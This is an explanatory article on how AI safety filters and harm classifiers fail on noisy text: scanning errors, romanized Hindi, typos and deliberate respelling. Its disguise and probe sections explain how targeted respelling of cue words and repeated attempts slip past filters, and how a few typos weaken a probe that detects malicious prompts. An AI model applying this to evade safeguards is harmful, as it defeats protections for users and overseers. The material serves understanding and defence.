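# Safety filters on noisy text: scanning errors, transliteration and disguised spelling

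## What is a safety filter, and what is a noisy channel?

A safety filter, or harm classifier, is a model that scores a text for harmfulness and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Websites run these filters on readers' comments, AI companies put them around chatbots, and developers use them to remove harmful text from language models' training data. Developers usually train the filters on clean text in standard spelling, but the text the filters receive is often messier. A scanner may have misread a page, a writer may have typed Hindi in Latin letters, and some writers deliberately respell words to evade a filter. Here is one harmless sentence in four versions.

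| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | The library closes at nine tonight. |
| Scanning errors | Tbe 1ibrary doses at nine to night. |
| Romanized Hindi | Library aaj raat nau baje band hogi. |
| Deliberate respelling | The libr@ry cl0ses at 9 2nite. |

The third line is a translation because the original is romanized text, which is text written in Latin letters from a language that normally uses another script. A Hindi speaker reads the original as easily as an English speaker reads the other three lines. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) cites decades of psychological research in which people understood misspelt text with little effort, sometimes without noticing the errors. The language software in the survey mostly lost accuracy on such text, though much of that evidence comes from models from around 2020, which are now outdated.

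### What goes in and what comes out

A harm classifier takes in a string of characters and, in most designs, outputs a number. In *BanglaVeilGuard*, Hassan and Hossain (2026) describe a simple filter for Bangla prompts. It counts runs of three to six characters, single words and pairs of words, and gives more weight to the rarer ones. It also takes a few measurements, such as the prompt's length and its share of Latin letters. A logistic model then turns the weighted counts and measurements into three probabilities that add up to one, for unsafe, safe and "safe-sensitive" (delicate but harmless) requests.

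The system refuses a prompt if its unsafe probability is 0.43 or more. If the unsafe probability is lower but none of the three probabilities exceeds 0.55, the system treats the result as uncertain and sends the prompt to review. Everything else passes to the chatbot. Hassan and Hossain also keep a stricter refusal cut-off of 0.35 to catch more unsafe prompts. A prompt with an unsafe probability of 0.38 and a safe probability of 0.60 passes under the 0.43 cut-off but is refused under the 0.35 one.

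Other filters produce coarser output. A word list returns only yes or no, and it rejects any document that contains a listed word, regardless of context. Guard models, which are harm classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of an AI system, often return labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba that label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. A strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe and a loose mode counts them as safe, so users in effect choose between two thresholds.

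Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives comments a toxicity score between 0 and 1 that needs careful interpretation. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the score does not correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or how many annotators would agree. Jigsaw normalised the score against a set of texts in which half were toxic, and researchers often did not report the thresholds they applied to it.

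### Where filters run

Perspective is also the standard example of comment moderation. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service.

Filters matter more in AI systems than they did in comment sections, and a filter's quality can now delay a product launch. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions. When a classifier flags a request, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in testing, mostly by letting through ordinary questions about health and schoolwork. Johnson's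 *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved.

The third place to filter is the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that detect, remove or redact sexual content and personal data before training starts. This is meant to prevent a model from reproducing such material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives some support for this approach in hazardous biology, where models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge after later tampering, but it also notes that filtering out toxic language has not given comparable protection. Speed matters less here than in a live chat, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings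 of a meeting on open AI systems, suggests running a larger and slower classifier offline than in production.

Scanned text also enters training data in bulk. Common Corpus, a large public-domain collection for training language models, consists mostly of books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. Much of it comes from optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of page images into text. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried an existing toxicity classifier on a sample. It tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless uses of words like "fear" and "army". That test is dated and covers only one classifier, which was built for web text. In response, the team ran an OCR corrector and trained a new classifier. The later *Common Corpus* (2025) lists both among the collection's tools, along with a program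 for estimating OCR error rates.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter sorts them like this.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, here 80/100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 45/900, or 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much alone. The threshold in use is called the filter's operating point. Reporting it as "80% of harmful texts caught at a 5% false-positive rate" is more informative than giving a cut-off such as 0.43, which has no meaning outside its own model.

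Many studies report macro F1 instead. For one class, F1 is twice the number of hits, divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses. For the harmful class, this gives 160/(160 + 45 + 20) = 0.71. For the harmless class, the false alarms and misses swap roles, which gives 1,710/(1,710 + 20 + 45) = 0.96. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.84. Its advantage over simple accuracy is that it gives a low score to a useless filter that flags nothing. Such a filter has 90% accuracy on these comments but a macro F1 of only 0.47.

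When noisy text makes a filter less accurate, macro F1 doesn't show whether the filter is missing more harmful comments, which is a safety problem, or flagging more harmless ones, which silences users. If misspellings cause a filter to catch 60 harmful comments instead of 80, with the same number of false alarms, macro F1 falls only from 0.84 to 0.77, even though the filter now misses twice as many harmful comments. If the filter still catches 80 but flags 87 harmless comments instead of 45, macro F1 also falls to 0.77.

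The operating point also affects the score, even on clean text. The larger Qwen3Guard model, with 8 billion parameters, has an F1 (out of 100) of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on one set of English prompts, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on another. Macro F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless texts, whereas true-positive and false-positive rates do not. In the Polish test set from *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025), 700 of the 900 texts are harmful, a much larger share than in ordinary traffic.

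Filters also make many mistakes on text without noise. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four training-data filters and three guard models on ordinary English web sentences. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, Qwen3Guard marked 68.3% of those mentioning transgender people as unsafe, compared with 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged content they examined. They saw only 500 sentences, weighted towards cases where the systems disagreed, so that figure is not an error rate for the web as a whole. Still, the damage from noise has to be measured against the mistakes filters already make without it.

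### The noisy channel

A noisy channel is a process that turns an intended text, *s*, into an observed text, *x*. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. The probability p(x|s) describes the channel by giving the chance of observing *x* when the intended text was *s*. For any *s*, the probabilities of all possible observed texts add up to one. A perfect channel puts all of that probability on *x* = *s*.

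The simplest useful model handles each character separately. Suppose a scanner reads each letter correctly 98% of the time and misreads the letter "l" as the digit "1" 1% of the time. The chance that it reads "library" correctly is 0.98⁷, or about 0.87. The chance that it produces "1ibrary" is 0.01 × 0.98⁶, or about 0.009. A character confusion matrix lists, for every pair of characters, the chance that the first is read as the second.

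Simulating inserted and deleted letters requires one more step, which Sperduti and Moreo adopt from Namysl and colleagues (2020). The method adds an empty symbol before every letter of a word and after the last one. It then picks a few positions at random and draws a replacement for each from the confusion matrix, which has a row and a column for the empty symbol. Replacing an empty symbol with a letter is an insertion, and replacing a letter with an empty symbol is a deletion. The method then removes the remaining empty symbols, so "spell" might become "smpell".

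Real channels are messier than this, since scanners, typists and people disguising a word each produce their own pattern of changes. The definition also doesn't imply that *x* is a mistake. Sperduti and Moreo point out that sociolinguists prefer to speak of spelling variation, and the Hindi line in the opening table contains no errors.

The channel is a problem for a filter because harmfulness depends on the intended text, but the filter receives only the observed text. In one PL-Guard example, a chatbot says in Polish that it has no knowledge of illegal ways to get into computer systems. Krasnodębska and colleagues removed accents and scrambled some letters but kept the label "safe", because the meaning had not changed. A good filter would still judge the sentence safe.

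### Character error rate

Three edit operations are enough to turn any string into any other: substituting one character for another, deleting a character and inserting one. The character error rate (CER) is the smallest number of such edits that turns the observed text into the correct one, which is called the reference, divided by the length of the reference:

CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the reference

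A computer finds the smallest number by filling in a grid, working out the distance between ever longer beginnings of the two texts.

The clean sentence about the library has 35 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. Repairing the scanned version takes three substitutions ("b" to "h" in the first word, "1" to "l" in the second, "d" to "c" in the third), one insertion (the missing "l" of "closes") and one deletion (the space inside "to night"). These five edits give a CER of 5/35, or 14%. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "ncie" for "nice", counts as two edits under this definition.

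A low CER can still mean many damaged words. In the example, four of the six words are wrong. If each character had an independent 5% chance of error, a seven-letter word would be error-free only about 70% of the time. Damaged words matter because most language models process text as subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as single characters. CER also gives every edit the same weight, so a missing comma counts as much as either of the two edits that turn "closes" into "doses".

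The measure also suits some channels better than others. Compared with the same sentence in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, the romanized line would count as having almost every character wrong, even though nobody misread or mistyped anything.

### Noisy text and wrong labels

The word "noise" has a second meaning in machine learning. The Qwen3Guard report uses "annotation noise" to mean wrong labels in its training data, such as a harmless text that a human or machine annotator marked as unsafe, or the reverse. The team trained models on half of the data and used them to improve the labels on the other half, leaving the texts unchanged. A noisy channel changes the characters in a text whose label is right. Better labels would not repair "Tbe 1ibrary", nor would a spelling corrector fix a wrong label.

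Noise in the text has two main remedies. A correction-first pipeline repairs the text before classifying it. Noise-aware training leaves the incoming text as it is and trains the classifier on corrupted examples with their original labels, so that noise does not change its output.

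## How do errors from scanning, transliteration and disguise differ?

Correcting text and training a filter on noisy examples both depend on knowing which changes to expect, so a method built for scanning errors can fail on disguised spelling.

| Channel | Random or chosen? | Spread or targeted? | Reversible? | Stable or changing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Random, but shaped by how letters look | Bunched on bad pages, whatever the words mean | Usually on good pages, often not on the worst | Stable for one OCR engine and one kind of print |
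| Typing | Mostly random slips, plus habitual misspellings | Spread across the text | Usually | Fairly stable for one keyboard and one group of writers |
| Transliteration | Chosen by sound and habit, with no wish to hide anything | Affects nearly every word | Usually, with context | Varies between writers and changes slowly |
| Disguise | Chosen to get past a filter | Targeted at the words that give the message away | By the intended readers, less reliably by software | Changes when the filter changes |

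### Scanning

OCR software tends to confuse characters that look alike. When it misreads a "1", it most often outputs "i", "t" or "l", and seldom "8" or "Q", according to Hemmer, Brachat and colleagues (2023) in *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts*. In the English OCR data they used, the average chance of a misreading was about 7% for characters overall and 14% for digits.

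Other errors affect whole words. Gupta, Dutta and colleagues (2018), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Quantitative Prosopography*, worked with scans of The Sun, a New York newspaper of the 1890s. In one short article, the scanning software turned "twenty" into "tnenty" and "confident" into "4anrliteii". It split "victory" into "v Icrory" and merged "The candidates are" into "Thernndldntesnra". It lost the hyphen where "exceptionally" broke across two lines, leaving "ex" and "ceptionally" as separate words. It also read "and" as "coil", which a spelling checker would miss because "coil" is a word.

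Scanning software sometimes reads every letter correctly but puts the words in the wrong order. *Word-Level Alignment of OCR and Ground Truth under Zoning and Reading-Order Errors* (2026) simulates three such faults: a block of text moved elsewhere on the page, paragraphs put in the wrong order, and two columns read straight across as if they were one.

Scanning errors also cluster in some documents. *Scrambled text* (Bourne, 2024) split 91 articles from nineteenth-century periodicals at their median CER of 17%. The better half had a median CER of 6% and the worse half 61%. If every character had an independent 17% chance of error, an article of 1,000 characters would nearly always have a CER between 14% and 20%. The average CER of a scanned collection can therefore be far from the CER of almost every page, and a filter may work normally on half the pages but receive near-gibberish on the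 rest.

### Counting confusions

To estimate a confusion table, researchers need both the OCR output and a human-checked transcript of the same text. They can align the two by tracing the path with the fewest edits back through the grid used to compute the edit distance. This pairs each character in the transcript with whatever the software produced in its place.

Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021), in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, illustrate this with "Google is a nice search engine." and the noisy version ".Googie 1s a mice search engine". The two differ by five edits, so the CER is 5/31, or 16%. Here is the count for some of the characters.

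| Correct character | Times in transcript | Read correctly | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 5 | 5 | none |
| i | 3 | 2 | once, as "1" |
| n | 3 | 2 | once, as "m" |
| l | 1 | 0 | once, as "i" |
| full stop | 1 | 0 | once, lost |

The fifth edit is the extra full stop at the start, which belongs in the row for the empty symbol. Dividing each count by the number of times the character occurs gives the estimated probability, so p("1"|"i") is 1/3. The same calculation gives "l" a 100% chance of misreading, but this estimate is unreliable because one sentence is far too little data. Hemmer and colleagues used 243,107 characters. Even large tables contain many zeros, so researchers often smooth them by giving a little probability to confusions that never occurred in the sample.

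A few confusions are common, and the rest form a long tail. *OCR4all* (2019) describes an open-source program for historical print that produces such tables automatically. In its example, the most common error makes up 6.69% of all errors, and the top five together make up only 17%. *Noisy Parallel Data Alignment* (2023) reports that error distributions vary by language and kind of text, with false insertions usually rarer than deletions and substitutions. It bases its own probabilities on a simple count of edits, like the one above.

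Counting errors one character at a time can misrepresent the mistakes that scanning software makes. In the previous section's example, the software made a single mistake, reading "cl" as "d", which turned "closes" into "doses". The alignment records two errors, a "c" read as "d" and a lost "l". Layout faults distort the count more. When two columns are interleaved, a naive alignment would record thousands of confusions between letters that the software read correctly, so researchers have to match up the right passages before they count.

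Checked transcripts are expensive, but in some collections OCR errors can be measured without them. Old newspapers often printed the same passage many times. *Leveraging Text Repetitions and Denoising Autoencoders in OCR Post-correction* (2019) reconstructs a probable original from the differing OCR copies and compares each copy with it.

All these tables suit OCR engines that recognise shapes. An OCR system built on a language model can also output a plausible word that was never on the page, and a table of similar letters does not predict that kind of error.

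### Typing

Typing errors happen when the writer's fingers slip or the writer doesn't know how to spell a word. Ingels (1996) summarises several older studies. The largest, by Pollock and Zamora, collected over 50,000 misspellings from scientific and scholarly databases. Omitted letters made up 34%, inserted letters 27%, substituted letters 19% and swapped adjacent letters 12.5%. Only 7.5% of the misspelled words had more than one error.

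In another of these studies, Kukich found that 27% of the misspellings in messages typed by deaf and hearing-impaired people over the telephone network involved a neighbouring key. *LipSpell* (Araujo, 2026), a recent spelling corrector, accounts for this by giving smaller penalties to substitutions between nearby keys. The penalty is about 0.33 for an adjacent key and rises with distance until it reaches 1 at three key-widths.

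*A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990) includes full confusion tables for typing errors in Associated Press newswire. The two most common substitutions are "e" typed for "a" (388 times) and "a" typed for "e" (342 times). Keyboard layout does not explain these errors, because the keys are not neighbours on a standard English keyboard, but the vowels often sound alike in unstressed syllables. Araujo gives "semetary" for "cemetery" as an example of spelling by sound. Such errors often change several letters at once and recur whenever the writer uses the word.

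The same tables show that typing errors bear little resemblance to scanning errors. Kernighan and colleagues counted no cases of "c" typed for "e", but "e" read as "c" is among the five most frequent errors in the *OCR4all* example. Scanning errors are also less concentrated in short words. Hemmer and colleagues cite earlier research in which words of four letters or fewer accounted for 63% of human misspellings but only 42.1% of OCR errors.

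Word-boundary errors vary with the medium. In the typed telephone messages, 13% of the errors were two words run together and 2% were split words. In handwritten essays by 15-year-olds, also reported in Ingels, 3% of the errors were words run together and 14% were split words.

Error rates depend heavily on what people are writing. Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, counted about 500 typing errors per million words in newswire from the late 1980s. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, put the error rate at 1–2% for people carefully retyping printed text and 10–15% for web searches. They also cite estimates that 25% to 40% of spelling errors produce another valid English word, such as "minuets" for "minutes". A filter for chat messages should therefore be designed to handle far more errors than edited news contains,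 including some that a dictionary check would miss.

### How error models developed

Grudin (1983), in a study of typing, traces letter confusion tables to a researcher named Lessenberry, who compiled some in 1928. Kernighan and colleagues turned such tables into probabilities for a spelling program at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They kept separate tables for omissions, insertions, substitutions and swaps. For omissions and insertions, the probability also depended on the preceding letter.

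Their best-known example is the typing error "acress". If the writer meant "actress", they left out a "t" after a "c", which happened 55 times in 470,000 occurrences of "ct", a probability of about 0.00012. If the writer meant "across", they typed "e" instead of "o", which happened 93 times in 10 million occurrences of "o", a probability of about 0.000009. The first slip is about 13 times as likely as the second. Correcting the error also requires knowing how common each word is and what the surrounding text says.

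Nobody had marked the errors in the newswire by hand, so the team started by treating all confusions as equally likely, ran the program on the misspelled words, counted the errors implied by its corrections, and repeated the process with the new counts. This took little effort, but it filled the tables with the program's own guesses. The program also considered only words one edit away from the misspelling.

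Ten years later Brill and Moore (2000), in *An Improved Error Model for Noisy Channel Spelling Correction*, modelled spelling errors as changes to strings of letters instead of single letters. In their model, a writer who types "fisikle" for "physical" divides the word into pieces and misspells some of them, writing "f" for "ph", "i" for "y", "k" for "c" and "le" for "al". The probability of the misspelling is the product of the probabilities of writing each piece that way.

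The model learns rewrites from misspellings aligned letter by letter with the correct words, with each error widened to include neighbouring letters. From "akgsual" for "actual", it learns "c" to "k", but also "ac" to "ak" and "ct" to "kgs", each with a fraction of a count. Over many examples, these counts build up for useful patterns but not for accidental ones. The error's position in the word also matters, since people often write "reluctent" for "reluctant" but rarely "entler" for "antler".

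On a test set drawn from 10,000 common misspellings, the model's top-ranked correction was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 89.5% using edits like those of the older program. The same method suits OCR, where changing "cl" to "d" can be treated as a single rewrite.

In *A Generative Probabilistic OCR Model for NLP Applications*, Kolak, Byrne and Resnik applied the noisy-channel framework to the whole OCR process, from the writing of the true text to the software's noisy output. Because such a model goes from true text to noisy text, researchers can use it to add errors to clean text, producing unlimited training and test examples with known correct versions.

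The simplest generators copy the confusion table and scale its error probabilities. In *Advancing Post-OCR Correction* (2024), doubling every probability doubles the expected character error rate (CER), and each chunk of text gets a random target CER between 0% and 15%. These random targets make the error rate vary somewhat between passages, though much less than in Bourne's periodicals.

Bourne built a Markov model, which here means a small random process that runs once for every character. The character may pass through unchanged, disappear or turn into another, and if it survives in either form the model may add one or more extra characters after it. The probabilities come from newspaper scans aligned with transcripts. To reach a target CER, Bourne sets each character's chance of being right to 1 − CER and multiplies its other probabilities by

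(1 − new chance of being right) / (1 − old chance of being right)

Suppose a letter is right 98% of the time, misread 1.5% and lost 0.5%. For a character error rate (CER) of 10%, both error probabilities are multiplied by 0.10/0.02 = 5, so the letter is right 90% of the time, misread 7.5% and lost 2.5%. The actual CER only approximates the target, because errors occur by chance and the model can keep adding characters. One sample with a target CER of 50% had an actual CER of 62%.

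*Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) still uses this generator to simulate OCR errors in novels. The generator's main weakness is that it treats each character independently, so it can reproduce a smudge that ruins six letters in a row only by chance.

Namysl and colleagues used a neural network to deal with this. They took 10 million English sentences, turned each into an image in one of 90 fonts, distorted the images and ran an OCR program on them. This gave them pairs of clean and noisy sentences without any manual transcription. They then trained a network to translate from clean to noisy text, one character at a time:

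p(x|s) = p(x₁|s) × p(x₂|x₁, s) × p(x₃|x₁, x₂, s) × …

Here *s* is the clean text and x₁, x₂ and so on are the noisy characters. Each noisy character depends on the clean text and on the noisy characters before it, so one error can make the next more likely. The network draws characters at random from these probabilities, so the same sentence can come out differently each time.

Real and simulated OCR errors are distributed differently across sentences. In the real OCR output, many sentences had few or no errors and some were barely legible. When confusion tables were used to simulate errors, the number per sentence followed a bell-shaped curve, with most sentences damaged to a similar degree. The neural generator came closer to the real pattern.

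This may explain why, in the group's 2020 work, training on noise from a realistic confusion table was no better than training on uniform noise. Both kinds spread errors too evenly. In *Leveraging Text Repetitions and Denoising Autoencoders in OCR Post-correction*, realistic noise did train better correctors than uniform noise, but the task there was to repair the text, while the 2020 work labelled words in noisy sentences.

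### Transliteration

Unlike text with scanning or typing errors, romanized text often has no correct version to compare it with. Official schemes give each Devanagari letter a fixed Latin counterpart, but people typing messages rarely follow them and instead write roughly what they hear. The Hindi word नहीं ("no" or "not") may appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nahee", and Hindi speakers accept all of these.

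In a noisy-channel model, a careful typist has a high probability of producing the intended spelling and a small probability of making each possible slip. A writer romanizing a word may use any of several ordinary spellings, so the probability is divided among them. For example, "nahin" has a character error rate (CER) of 25% when measured against "nahi", even though both spellings are equally acceptable.

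One romanized spelling can also stand for several Hindi words. Hindi has a "d" made with the tongue against the teeth and another made with the tongue curled back, and it distinguishes long from short "a". Casual romanization often drops both distinctions, so "dal" can stand for दाल (lentils), दल (a group or political party) or डाल (a branch). Spelling it "daal" shows that the vowel is long, which rules out दल but not डाल. Some romanized words are also spelled like English ones: "the" can mean "were", "to" can mean "then" and "main" can mean "I". Software that expects English has no basis for flagging these spellings as unusual.

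Spelling can vary like this within a single script. Hebrew writers may include or leave out certain letters that mark vowels, so Araujo gives those letters their own insertion and deletion weights. Sperduti and Moreo cite the simpler case of "labor" and "labour", neither of which is standard in all English. Spelling varies far more in romanized text, which also contains ordinary typing errors. It is hard to tell whether an unfamiliar spelling is an error or a variant without knowing the community's habits.

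### Disguise

People misspell words on purpose for many reasons, including those Sperduti and Moreo mention: stretching a word for emphasis, showing membership of a group, writing in dialect and avoiding censorship. Disguise here means respelling a text so that people can still read it but a filter will miss it.

A writer disguising a message chooses which words to change, so the amount of noise is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a filter's decision on a 100-word message depends on two words, and the filter misses the message only if both are damaged. Random errors in 5% of words would damage both in one message in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). A writer who changes just those two words gets past the filter every time, with only 2% of the words altered. Real filters use more evidence than this, but any filter that relies heavily on a few words has the same weakness.

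The choice also changes what a test should measure. For random noise, the relevant figure is the average over everything the channel might produce:

average miss rate = sum over all *x* of p(x|s) × miss(x)

Here miss(*x*) is 1 if the filter misses version *x* of a harmful text *s*, and 0 if it catches it. A filter fails against disguise if miss(*x*) is 1 for any version that people can still read, because the writer needs only one version that works. It can therefore fail even when its average miss rate is very low.

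Writers who disguise their spelling can also try again. If one readable respelling in ten gets past a filter, a test with random respellings will show a 10% miss rate, but a writer who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through. The writer can often see at once whether the post stays up, then reuse the successful version or share it. Limiting repeated attempts helps against this but does not reduce scanning errors.

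This makes disguise hard to describe with a confusion table. A table built from the posts a filter has caught will leave out the disguises that got past it, which matter most, unless users report them or moderators find them. Updating the filter to catch a popular respelling also gives writers a reason to abandon it, so the table goes out of date faster than one for a scanner or a keyboard.

A disguised message has to remain readable to its audience, which limits how much the writer can alter it. Scanning has no such limit, and a damaged page can be illegible to everyone. Defenders can use the limit on disguise, but they can't treat odd spelling as proof of bad intent. A digit in place of a letter may be a disguise in a comment, a misreading in a scanned newspaper or a joke between friends.

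## Why can a few wrong characters change a verdict?

A person who reads "doctro" recognises it as a typo for "doctor", but most language models, and the filters built on them, receive the text as a series of numbers that doesn't include the number for "doctor".

### How a word becomes tokens

A tokenizer is a program that turns text into subword tokens. It usually starts by cutting the text at spaces and punctuation. It then divides each chunk into strings from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each string with its number. The model uses that number to look up an embedding, a long list of values that initially represents the token's meaning.

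Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a tokenizer's vocabulary, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer built from web pages may even have a token for the frequent typo "teh".

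Suppose a toy tokenizer has learned the six merges below. It applies them to every new word in the order it learned them.

| Merge | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |
| o + r | d, o, c, t, or | no change |
| r + o | no change | d, o, c, t, ro |
| d + o | do, c, t, or | do, c, t, ro |
| c + t | do, ct, or | do, ct, ro |
| ct + or | do, ctor | no change |
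| do + ctor | doctor | no change |

Swapping the last two letters of "doctor" removed the pair "or", which the last two merges depended on, so one familiar token became three fragments. Meta's Llama 3.2 tokenizer splits "doctro" into the same three fragments, while GPT-4o's splits it into "doct" and "ro". All of these tokenizers keep "doctor" whole.

Some fragments of a misspelled word are common words with their own meanings. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one extra letter turns "young" into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". A filter that has learned what "young" contributes to a sentence then receives the pronoun "you" and the fragment "neg" instead.

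An error can also change a model's answer without splitting a word into pieces. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 small language models that differed only in their tokenizers and gave them easy multiple-choice questions. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made six of the 14 answer wrongly, even though both words have their own tokens. Across typos, scanning errors, missing spaces and similar noise, accuracy fell by an average of 15% in English and 21% in the other four languages, relative to clean text. A model that got 80% of the clean English questions right would therefore get 68% of the noisy ones right. The questions tested general knowledge, so these figures don't measure how many harmful texts a filter would miss.

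### How many words survive

A word is intact only if all its characters are correct. If character errors are independent and occur at rate *e*, a word of *L* letters is intact with probability (1 − *e*)^*L*.

| Character error rate | 3 letters | 6 letters | 12 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 89% | 78% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |

Long words are at greater risk, and they are often the specific ones, such as "veterinarian", that give away what a text is about.

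Losing one word matters less if the text has others that support the same verdict. Suppose a text contains *k* cue words of six letters each, and a filter flags the text if at least one cue is intact. If noise changes each letter independently with probability *e*, the filter misses the text only when every cue is damaged, which happens with probability (1 − (1 − *e*)⁶)^*k*.

| Character error rate | Missed with 1 cue | Missed with 3 cues | Missed with 5 cues |
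|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 0.15% | 0.002% |
| 5% | 26% | 1.9% | 0.13% |
| 10% | 47% | 10% | 2.3% |

A one-line comment may contain only one cue for the filter, and a few wrong characters can hide it. Scattered errors rarely hide every cue in a long article on one subject, because it usually contains many.

Long texts lose this protection when errors cluster. The median error rate was 6% in the better half of Bourne's periodicals and 61% in the worse half. The toy filter with three cues would miss about 3% of articles at the lower rate and 99% at the higher. Deliberate disguise also removes the protection, because a writer who identifies the cue words can damage all five with five edits.

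Filters add up evidence from many words and compare the total with a threshold. A harmful text that scores just above the threshold may drop below it after a single typo, while one that scores far above it can lose several cues and still be flagged. Noise can also push a harmless text above the threshold. If a scanner misreads "closes" as "doses", a sentence about library hours gains a word that a filter may associate with drugs.

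### What a typo does inside a model

Some filters work on a language model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It often uses only the activations at the last token of the user's message, because by that point the model has processed everything before it.

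In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how ordinary typing errors change these activations in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In 100 prompts, they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard and compared the activation at the affected token before and after. An activation can be pictured as an arrow. One typo rotated it by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer, and barely changed its length.

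Rotating an arrow of length *R* by an angle θ moves its tip by 2*R* sin(θ/2), so a 50-degree rotation moves the tip by about 85% of the arrow's length. The effect on a linear probe's score depends on the direction the tip moves. If it moves at right angles to the probe's weights, the score stays the same.

These measurements used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. The rotation therefore comes from replacing one token with another, and the study didn't measure how much splitting a word into more tokens would add.

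The disturbance fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens after the typo. In Llama, a typo ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the final activation by only 4.7 degrees. Replacing the final question mark with a slash, right next to where the probe reads, rotated it by 26.4 degrees. For comparison, the final activations of two different prompts were typically 34.6 degrees apart.

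David and colleagues then tested a linear probe on Llama's activations with 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. About a third were malicious, including harmful requests, scams and attempts to override the model's instructions. They trained the probe on clean prompts and tested it on prompts with several typing errors, mostly near the end: mistyped letters, a capital typed too early, the wrong final punctuation. The edits averaged 3.3 characters per prompt.

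| Measure | Clean | With edits |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |
| Malicious prompts caught at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Malicious prompts caught at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, combining several kinds of slips raised the share of malicious prompts that the probe missed from 2.6% to 14.6%. Resetting the threshold for the noisy prompts does not undo this, since the 14.6% already assumes a threshold that keeps false positives at 1%. The combination was a stress test, not an estimate of how often users make these errors together.

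### Why AUC hardly moved

AUC, or area under the curve, summarises a filter's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of harmful texts caught against the share of harmless texts flagged at each threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A filter that scores texts at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful text above every harmless one has an AUC of 1.

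Two filters can have the same AUC but perform very differently in use. Suppose each filter scores 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Filter A ranks three harmless texts highest, followed by all the harmful ones. Filter B ranks 97 harmful texts highest and the other three below all the harmless texts. With either filter, the harmful text scores higher in 97% of the possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, so both have an AUC of 0.97. If at most one harmless text may be flagged, filter A catches no harmful texts and filter B catches 97.

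This happens because false-positive rates from 0% to 1% take up only a hundredth of the plot's width, so even a filter that lost all its detection in that range would lose at most 0.01 of AUC. In *Latent Undertow*, the gap between the clean and noisy curves was 12 points at 1% false positives and 2.8 points at 5%. If the gap averaged 12 points below 1% and then narrowed linearly, false-positive rates up to 5% would account for about 0.0042 of the 0.0055 fall in AUC. The curve hardly changed over the remaining 95% of the plot, where few services would set a threshold.

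The probe scores each prompt from 0 to 1. The edits left the median malicious prompt's score unchanged, but one malicious prompt in twenty lost 0.49 or more. AUC barely falls, because such a prompt still outranks most harmless ones, which have very low scores, but the prompt can fall below a strict threshold.

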